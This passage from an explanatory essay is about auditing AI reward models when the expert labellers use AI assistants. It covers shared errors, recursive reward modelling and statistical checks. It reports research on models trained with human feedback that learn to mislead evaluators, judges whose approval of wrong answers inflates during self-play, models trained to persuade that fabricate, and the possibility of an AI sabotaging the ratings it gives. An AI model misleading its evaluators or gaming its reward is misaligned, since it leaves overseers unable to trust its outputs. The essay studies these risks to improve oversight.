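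A larger trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. British screening rounds are three years apart, so a full count of interval cancers will take longer than the trial's three years.

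### Comparing assisted and unassisted experts

When the correct answers are unknown, disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that disagreement proves at least one judge is wrong, whereas judges who agree could all be mistaken.

An auditor can learn more by randomly choosing which items the experts label with an assistant, because this makes the assisted and unassisted items equally difficult on average. Each expert should label some items with the assistant and some without, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison.

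Suppose the reward model agrees with 74 percent of the unassisted labels and 82 percent of the assisted ones. The auditor would need roughly 420 items in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise this large. A real rise would still have at least two possible explanations, which this table shows per 1,000 items.

| | Better labels | Copied errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's true accuracy | 90% | 80% |
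| Wrong labels without assistance | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, the model repeats | 20 | 20 |
| **Agreement without assistance** | **74%** | **74%** |
| Wrong labels with assistance | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, the model repeats | 10 | 60 |
| **Agreement with assistance** | **82%** | **82%** |

If the labels got better, the assistant halved the experts' errors, and the assisted audit underrates the reward model by 8 points. If the experts copied errors, the assistant removed some of their mistakes but replaced them with ones the reward model shares, and the audit overrates the model by 2 points. The agreement rates are the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use them to determine which explanation is right.

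An auditor can use items with known answers to tell whether AI assistance improved the experts' labels or led them to copy errors. Suppose the auditor mixes 200 such items into each group without telling the experts which they are. In either case, the assisted experts would mislabel about 20 of their 200. The reward model would make the same error on about two of those 20 if the labels had improved, and on about 12 if the experts had copied errors. The experiments that gave radiologists and physicians deliberately wrong advice used known answers in a similar way.

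### Crossing assistants and reward models

An auditor who suspects that a developer's assistant favours the same developer's reward model can test assistants and reward models from two developers, A and B. Experts label some randomly chosen items with A's assistant and others with B's, and both reward models score all of them. The agreement rates might look like this:

| | Labels made with A's assistant | Labels made with B's assistant |
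|---|---|---|
| A's reward model | 86% | 78% |
| B's reward model | 77% | 79% |

The matched pairs add up to 165 (86 + 79), 10 points more than the mismatched pairs, which add up to 155 (78 + 77).

If A's assistant merely led to better labels, both reward models would tend to agree more with those labels. If A's reward model were merely more accurate, it would tend to agree more with both sets. Such general advantages largely cancel out in the comparison. To see what remains, let $s_{AB}$ be the share of items that A's reward model and the labels made with B's assistant both get wrong, and define the other three shares in the same way. It follows from the agreement formula that

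$$\text{excess} = 2\,(s_{AA} + s_{BB} - s_{AB} - s_{BA})$$

An excess of 10 percentage points means that the shared-error rates of the two matched pairs add up to 5 points more than those of the two mismatched pairs. A small part of the excess could arise even if errors were independent. For example, if A's reward model and the labels made with A's assistant each had an error rate 5 points higher than their B counterparts, chance overlap would add half a point to the excess.

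Which reward model ranks first also depends on the assistant. When the experts use A's assistant, A's reward model leads by 9 points, and when they use B's, B's reward model leads by 1. An auditor who had used only one assistant would have missed this.

The excess doesn't show how much each developer contributes to it. Most of the extra shared errors could come from A's pair, or the two pairs could contribute equally. The measure is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 8 points if 400 items are labelled using each assistant, so an excess of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from chance.

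A larger problem is that the test can't detect a blind spot shared by all the models. If both assistants and both reward models overlook links, and the experts follow the assistants, all four agreement rates rise by the same amount and the excess stays the same. Hossain and colleagues found about as much error correlation between frontier models from different companies as between models from one company. The test may therefore miss much of the overlap, and an excess near zero would not show that the labels were independent of the reward models.

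### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for errors. Suppose two reviewers separately search the same outputs. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 40, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total must be 60:

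$$\frac{30 \times 40}{20} = 60$$

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so the estimate implies that 10 remain.

That calculation assumes that the second reviewer was no more likely to find an error if the first reviewer had found it. In practice, both tend to notice the obvious errors. The second reviewer therefore finds a larger share of the errors the first reviewer found than of all errors, which makes the estimated total too low. In an extreme case, the outputs might contain another 40 errors that neither reviewer could recognise. The true total would be 100, but the estimate would still be 60.

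False alarms can instead make the estimate too high. If 5 of the 30 reported errors and 10 of the 40 were spurious, and none of the 20 shared errors were, the correct calculation would be 25 × 30 / 20, or about 38. An auditor therefore has to confirm the reported errors before using the formula.

Kelly and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of capture–recapture with real outcomes. The original screening found 876 cancers, and the AI flagged about 1,082 of the women who had or later developed cancer. About 800 were in both groups. The method would estimate about 1,185 cancers in total, but doctors eventually found 2,001.

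Many of the later cancers were probably not visible at the original screening. In Subelack and colleagues' study of interval cancers, radiologists looking back could see signs of 31 percent of them. If the same share applied here, about 1,225 cancers would have been visible, which is close to the estimate. The method may therefore give a reasonable count of the errors that reviewers like these could find. It can't count the errors that neither could see, which matter most to an auditor worried about shared blind spots.

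Some versions of the method replace the assumption of independence with a different one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes estimators that assume two medical tests are associated to the same degree in people with and without the disease. For code review, that would mean using the overlap between reviewers' false alarms to infer the overlap between their detections, and there is no general reason to expect the two to match.

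### Inferring the truth from patterns of agreement

Latent class models estimate each judge's accuracy without known answers. They treat whether an output is flawed or sound as a hidden category and estimate the error rates that best explain the judges' verdicts. If several judges tend to agree with each other, a judge who often disagrees with them will usually get a low accuracy estimate.

Suppose three judges each mark outputs as flawed or sound. Let $p$ be the share of flawed outputs, $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ the judges' detection rates, and $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ their false-alarm rates. If their errors are independent among flawed outputs and among sound ones, the probability that all three mark an output as flawed is

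$$p\,D_1D_2D_3 + (1-p)\,F_1F_2F_3$$

The other seven patterns of verdicts have similar expressions. The eight probabilities must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, namely $p$ and two rates for each judge. This is why researchers usually need at least three judges.

If two of the judges might share errors, the model needs at least one more unknown to describe how strongly. That makes at least eight unknowns but still only seven numbers, so the auditor may be unable to tell from the data whether the two judges agree because both are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Adding more judges provides more patterns, but the auditor still has to assume which judges might share errors and in what way. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that a model that allows for every possible correlation has no unique solution unless researchers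 fix some of its values or use outside information about them.

Wrongly assuming that judges err independently can make the best one look worse than it is. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests on 500 patients, 1,000 times. In one scenario, four similar tests tended to miss the same infected patients, while the fifth worked differently and almost never gave a false alarm (99 percent specificity). A latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the fifth test's specificity. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 8 percent of the simulations, compared with 97 percent for a model that allowed for the correlation.

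When the four similar tests all missed an infection that the fifth detected, the model tended to classify the detection as a false alarm. The same could happen in an audit with four AI judges built on similar models and one independent expert. If only the expert noticed the flaw in Answer C, the analysis might count this as the expert's error.

Real data may not reveal which assumption about shared errors is right. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. One test, which tried to grow the bacteria in a laboratory, had an estimated sensitivity of 60 percent in a model that allowed the other four tests' errors to be correlated among infected patients, 74 percent in a model that allowed this among uninfected patients, and 67 percent in a model that allowed both. The third model predicted the data best, but the other two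 came close. They recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers are unsure that it exists. They also find that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

### Correcting for known error rates

When earlier research has measured how often the reference standard is wrong, an auditor may be tempted to correct the result with a formula. If errors are independent and a share $r$ of the labels is wrong, the agreement formula gives

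$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - r}{1-2r}$$

In the earlier example with 10 percent of labels wrong, the formula correctly turns a measured accuracy of 74 percent into 80 percent when the errors are independent. But if shared errors had already brought the measured accuracy to the true 80 percent, the formula would wrongly raise it to 87.5 percent.

In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested two formulas for correcting sensitivity and specificity. When errors were independent, the 1981 formula from Staquet and colleagues recovered the true values well, but Brenner's 1996 formula did worse than no correction. When errors were correlated, both formulas performed poorly unless the correlation was close to zero.

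In one of the correlated scenarios, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, and the reference standard had 90 percent for both. If 30 percent of the patients were ill, as in the other main scenarios, the new test would have a measured sensitivity of 82 percent, which Staquet's formula would change to 101 percent. An impossible result like this should make an auditor suspect shared errors, but it doesn't prove them, because Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also obtained impossible values with independent errors, especially when the condition was very rare or very common.

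An auditor can report how the result changes with the assumed overlap between the experts' errors and the reward model's, instead of relying on one correction. A sample with known answers would show how often the reward model repeats the experts' wrong labels, which would narrow the range of possible results.

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the approach with a stool test for bowel cancer that had a sensitivity of 90 percent. They calculated that two rounds of testing, counting a positive result in either round, would have a sensitivity of 99 percent if the errors were independent and 92 percent if they had a correlation of 0.75. The same patients' repeat tests found no additional cancers, so the sensitivity remained at 90 percent. Only ten of the patients had cancer, but the example shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that a second opinion from a similar assistant will catch what the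 first one missed.

The tests in this table answer different questions, so an auditor will usually need more than one.

| Test | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Known mistakes that both the experts and the reward model miss | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, or how common each kind is |
| Checkable outcomes | Wrong labels on checkable items, even when every judge agrees with them | Shared errors on items that no test or later event can settle |
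| Random assignment of assistance | Whether assistance brings labels closer to the reward model's verdicts | Whether the labels improved or the experts copied errors, unless some answers are known |
| Crossed assistants and reward models | Extra shared errors when both come from the same developer | Blind spots common to all the models |
| Capture–recapture | Roughly how many errors remain, if the reviewers' detections are independent | Errors that neither reviewer could recognise |
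| Latent class models | Each judge's error rates, if the assumptions about shared errors are right | Whether judges agree because they are accurate or because they share mistakes, without added assumptions |
| Correction formulas | The effect of a known rate of wrong labels, if errors are independent | The effect of shared errors |

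## Whether AI-assisted judgment can validate AI without circularity

The best tests for shared errors need outputs whose correct labels don't come from the assistant. On the hardest outputs, where experts most want help, there may be no such labels. An auditor who relies on assisted experts there seems to be arguing in a circle:

1. An auditor should trust labels made with an assistant only after someone has shown that the assistant is reliable on outputs of that kind.
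2. Showing this requires correct labels for outputs of that kind.
3. For the hardest outputs, only experts who use the assistant can produce such labels.
4. Evidence that already depends on trusting a source can't show that the source is reliable.
5. So an auditor should not trust labels made with an assistant on the hardest outputs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one of the four premises.

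### Confirming an error and trusting a silence

Premise 1 is too strong, because some labels made with an assistant don't depend on trusting it. Suppose a critique model comments that Answer C follows links out of `/safedir`. The expert creates a link to a file outside the directory, runs the code and sees it open the file. The label "insecure" rests on what the expert saw, so it would be just as well supported if the comment had been a lucky guess.

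When the assistant flags nothing, an expert can't confirm its judgment in this way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error, and the assistant never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80 of the errors, 20 remain among the 920 outputs it passes, or about 2 percent. If it catches only 20, then 80 remain among 980, or about 8 percent. The reliability of a clean review therefore depends on the assistant's detection rate, which is what the auditor was trying to establish.

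The same problem arises when experts compare two outputs, even if they have confirmed an error in one. A confirmed security flaw in Answer A shows that A is insecure, but the label "B is better than A" also assumes that B contains nothing worse. The expert's only evidence for that may be that the assistant reported no such flaw.

### From checkable outputs to harder ones

An auditor could instead deny premise 2, measure the assistant's accuracy on outputs that a test can check, and extend the result to harder ones. Laboratories similarly check a scale with known weights before weighing unknown objects. The scale's mechanism works the same way for both, but an assistant may make different errors on harder outputs. Easy outputs can also make it look more accurate than it is.

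Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen models on grade-school maths problems by self-play. A model answered each question several times, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to make the accepted answers more likely. Zhou kept the key hidden from the model and used it to measure how many answers were correct.

When the models could reason before answering, they were right on 76 to 88 percent of questions, and after training the judge overstated their accuracy by 9 to 13 points. When Zhou suppressed the reasoning, one model was right on 21 percent of questions, and the judge ended up overstating its accuracy by about 74 points. The questions were still grade-school maths, but validating the judge on models that could reason would have given little warning of this larger error.

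Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a judge can overstate accuracy by at most $1-a$ when a share $a$ of the answers is correct. A judge that approves everything is off by 10 points when 90 percent of answers are right and by 70 points when 30 percent are. An auditor can remove this effect by measuring the approval rate on wrong answers alone, but that rate also differed. After training, the judge approved 91 percent of wrong answers in the harder setting and 54 percent in an easier one.

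The auditor can also sort the checkable outputs by difficulty and see whether the assistant's detection rate falls as difficulty rises. A steady rate over a wide range would be a fair reason to trust the assistant on outputs slightly beyond that range, but the auditor would be guessing about outputs far beyond it.

### What made thermometers better

Premise 1 also requires us to prove that a method is reliable before we trust it at all, and the history of temperature measurement is a well-known counterexample. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists developed good thermometers without already having one to test them against. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the temperature, which they were trying to measure with the mercury.

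The scientists who developed thermometers began with the human sense of hot and cold and used it to judge crude instruments. Later they trusted the instruments over the sense, for example when the same water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. They then used better instruments to correct the crude ones. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. By analogy, an auditor could begin with unaided experts, use their judgments to build an assistant, and then use the assistant to correct some of those judgments.

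The thermometers improved because their readings could conflict. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers agreed much better. He didn't need to know the true temperature to prefer air, since conflicting readings can't all be right. But agreement is weaker evidence, because the readings of thermometers with the same flaw would also agree.

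Chang's account therefore helps an auditor only where premise 3 is at least partly false, so that something other than the assistant provides evidence about the hardest outputs. That evidence might come from a test, an outside record, a person, or an assistant with different weaknesses. Adding more frontier models may not be enough, because their errors correlate even across companies. Several of them could agree and still be wrong, like mercury thermometers made from the same glass.

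### Circular track records

A famous example supporting premise 4 comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), and *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* also discusses it. A driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge is accurate. Each day she reads it, believes what it shows, and notes that the reading matches the amount of fuel she now believes is in the tank. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. Her reasoning is clearly flawed, even if the gauge happens to be accurate, because no reading could ever have counted against it.

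Checking the tank with a dipstick for one day would have given Roxanne better evidence about her gauge than ten days of its own readings. An auditor can repeat her mistake on a large scale by scoring an assistant against labels from experts who accepted its verdicts. The assistant will then appear nearly flawless.

But premise 4 may rule out too much. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Someone might check many past perceptions and find that nearly all were correct, but they would have to use perception to check them. Alston distinguishes this from ordinary circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Here, the person instead has to rely on the conclusion in practice to obtain the premises.

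Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument for the reliability of perception can still justify its conclusion. If a person can be justified in believing that there is a tree outside without first proving that eyesight is reliable, many such beliefs can together support the claim that it is. But the argument can't rationally convince someone who really doubts perception, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many current theories of knowledge allow people to gain knowledge through such arguments. Lynch and Silva reply that accepting them has greater drawbacks than even Alston thought.

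Alston's defence does little to justify relying on an AI assistant. An audit is for people who haven't yet decided whether to trust the system, and a circular argument can't persuade them. Alston was also writing about sources, such as perception, that people can't check without using them. But an auditor can check an assistant without relying on it, by testing it on planted errors, running code, or asking people who haven't seen its comments.

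The circularity objection to AI-assisted experts also applies to unaided ones, because the usual way to check an expert on the hardest outputs is to ask other experts with similar training. An auditor who accepts unaided experts as a reference standard has already accepted some circularity. The two standards can differ in how likely they are to share the audited model's errors, and an auditor can at least partly measure that.

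### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed deliberately relying on assisted evaluators. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an assistant, $A_1$, on tasks they can judge alone. They use $A_1$ to help them judge the outputs of a more capable system, $A_2$, then use $A_2$ to help them judge $A_3$, and so on. This is a reply to premise 3 because people evaluate each new system with help from the one before it, so the dependence forms a chain rather than a circle, starting with unaided judgment.

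"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading each draft in full would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, track the characters, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way as the novel-writing system.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge two weak points in the chain. The list of checks has to be complete, because training may push any unchecked aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one system propose the list and another point out what is missing, but this fails if both overlook the same thing. They also acknowledge that all the systems might share parameters or be copies of one model, which would make them much more likely to overlook the same things.

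Errors may also accumulate. Leike and colleagues compare the chain to a proof by induction: if unaided people train $A_1$ well, and each good assistant leads to another good one, then every system in the chain is good. But that holds only if the errors stay bounded, and they left open whether they would. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let $e_k$ be the share of wrong evaluations in round $k$, $a$ the share of new errors in each round, and $s$ the number of errors that each earlier error leads to in the next round:

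$$e_k = a + s \times e_{k-1}$$

Suppose the error rate starts at zero and each round adds 2 percentage points of new errors. If $s$ is 0.5, the error rate levels off at 4 percent. After ten rounds, it reaches 20 percent if $s$ is 1 and about 52 percent if $s$ is 1.2. The average $s$ can be misleading, because most errors might fade quickly while each round passes on one type in full.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it "a very open question" whether the resulting system would be aligned with human intentions, even if each reward model perfectly captured the judgments of a person consulting the previous system.

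Some evidence suggests that the individual steps are feasible. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people either evaluate answers directly or judge critiques of critiques. The higher-order judgments led to more accurate evaluations with similar effort and time. But a chain of critiques only covers points that somebody has raised, so if no one mentions links, judging critiques of critiques won't bring them up.

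### A blind spot over four rounds of training

Suppose experts labeling code and their critique model both overlook links. The experts then label answers like C as secure, so the next reward model learns to give no reward for resolving links. The next critique model may learn not to mention links. If it does mention them, raters who don't see the problem mark the comment as a nitpick, and training makes such comments rarer.

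Resolving links also takes extra code. If labellers slightly prefer short answers, a language model trained with this reward will gradually drop the step. Meanwhile, the reward model gets better at recognising every flaw that the labels do record. With invented numbers, the audits might look like this:

| Round | Outputs with the unnoticed flaw | Reward model's measured accuracy | Reward model's true accuracy |
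|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 5% | 92% | 87% |
| 3 | 12% | 94% | 82% |
| 4 | 25% | 96% | 71% |

The reward model and the assisted experts both approve every output with the flaw, so the audit counts their shared errors as successes. Measured accuracy rises by 6 points while true accuracy falls by 17. The experts could label consistently in every round without noticing the problem. A stolen password file, or a single test with a link, would reveal it at any stage.

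Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a general formula for audits of systems that improve over several rounds. Let $b$ be the amount by which the judge used in training overrates a system, and let $\lambda$ measure how much of that bias the audit's grader shares. If the grader's other errors average out, then on average

$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda \times (b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

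If training raises the judge's bias from 2 to 12 points and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the audit overstates the improvement by 6 points. Fresh test questions don't help, because the bias is in the grader.

Chen and colleagues explain that an auditor needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias to estimate $\lambda$. They suggest a check that a computer can run, a fixed set of labelled items, or an expert panel with measured agreement. Agreement is not enough if the experts are AI-assisted, because reading the same assistant's comments can lead them to agree.

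### Training that makes errors more convincing

Zhou's self-play experiment reproduced part of this process. In the setting without reasoning, the judge's approval rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent. Approval of the wrong answers also rose among models that took no part in the training, from 48 to 57 percent for a Llama model and from 76 to 92 percent for a Gemma model.

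Combining judges didn't solve the problem. When Zhou used unanimous approval by Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41 to 73 percent. In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the judge's overstatement hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method.

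One remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. The judge then approved 1 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it was instructed to recompute the answer. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem, so the remedy is weakest on problems it can't solve, which are also the ones premise 3 is about. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse.

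These were small models that Zhou had deliberately handicapped. When a Gemma model judged its own answers, only three of five training runs showed inflation. The experiment shows that the drift can happen but does not establish how often it happens in the training of frontier models.

The best-known evidence about human judges is weaker than it first appeared. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on human approval. After the model was trained this way, evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming tasks. On questions about stories, it rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent with a general reward model and from 42.9 to 58.5 percent with a task-specific one.

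In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. The training program cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never received the stories. Under those conditions, a model could learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

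The critics then repeated the story task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full text, and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text, but one of their own experiments doesn't fully support this explanation. When they kept the newer model and brought back the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The older model or another detail of the set-up must also have mattered.

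The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, an online version of the critique, that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source, so a reward model that isn't given the story is realistic. This is a fair point for an auditor, because experts who don't know about links also lack the deciding fact. The study is reasonable evidence of what can happen when evaluators lack such facts, but poor evidence about training in which they have them.

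*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested a more extreme case, rewarding models only for changing a listener's belief. After this training, two Qwen models produced more than four times as many fabrications per game as before. Ordinary training rewards approval, which comes close to rewarding persuasion on questions where the evaluator can't tell true from false.

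### Whether experts keep their unaided skill

People working without AI can catch an assistant's errors only as long as their own judgment stays good. In the 2025 Polish endoscopy study, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths about a fifth less often after their centres adopted an AI tool, though the tool may not have caused the decline.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, the fact-checkers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, although much of the pool's practice in between had been with an AI assistant. The less accurate raters may have dropped out, which would exaggerate the improvement.

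The two results are compatible because the fact-checkers were learning a new task, while the doctors had an established skill to lose. Labelling with an assistant might teach beginners and still let specialists get out of practice. Neither study followed experts through months of labelling AI outputs, so the size of the risk in an audit is unknown.

Recursive reward modelling would add to that risk. Leike and colleagues expect people to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each successive level and to leave more of the details to automated systems. The people at the end of a long chain would therefore get the least practice at detailed checking, though they would be the ones who had to notice if it had gone wrong.

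### Accuracy or independence

Some researchers think unaided people are already the worse standard. Shi and colleagues describe the human evaluator as fast becoming the weak link in AI oversight. If an auditor refuses all assistance, every flaw the experts missed stays in the reference standard, and any reward model that detects one is penalized for it.

Others want to preserve human judgment that AI hasn't influenced, even if it is less accurate. Jain and colleagues expect a combination of people and AI to be harder to fool than either alone. They also argue that people have to be consulted because human values keep changing, and that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings it gives. The last two reasons would still hold if AI judges became more accurate than every expert.

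Shi and colleagues' data support keeping people involved. The errors of unaided crowd workers correlated at 0.41 with those of the AI models, while the errors of the two models, Sonnet and Gemini, correlated at 0.60 with each other. If the right answer were always chosen when either source had it, combining a model with a group of people would give 78 to 79 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for combining the two models.

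Independence from the reward model should count for more in an audit than in ordinary labelling. Over the four rounds of the `/safedir` example, a reference standard that shared the reward model's blind spot made the model look better each time it got worse. But independence alone is not enough. Coin tosses are independent of every reward model, and an auditor who used them as labels would measure about 50 percent accuracy for every model. Labels from unaided experts are almost as useless where those experts do little better than guess.
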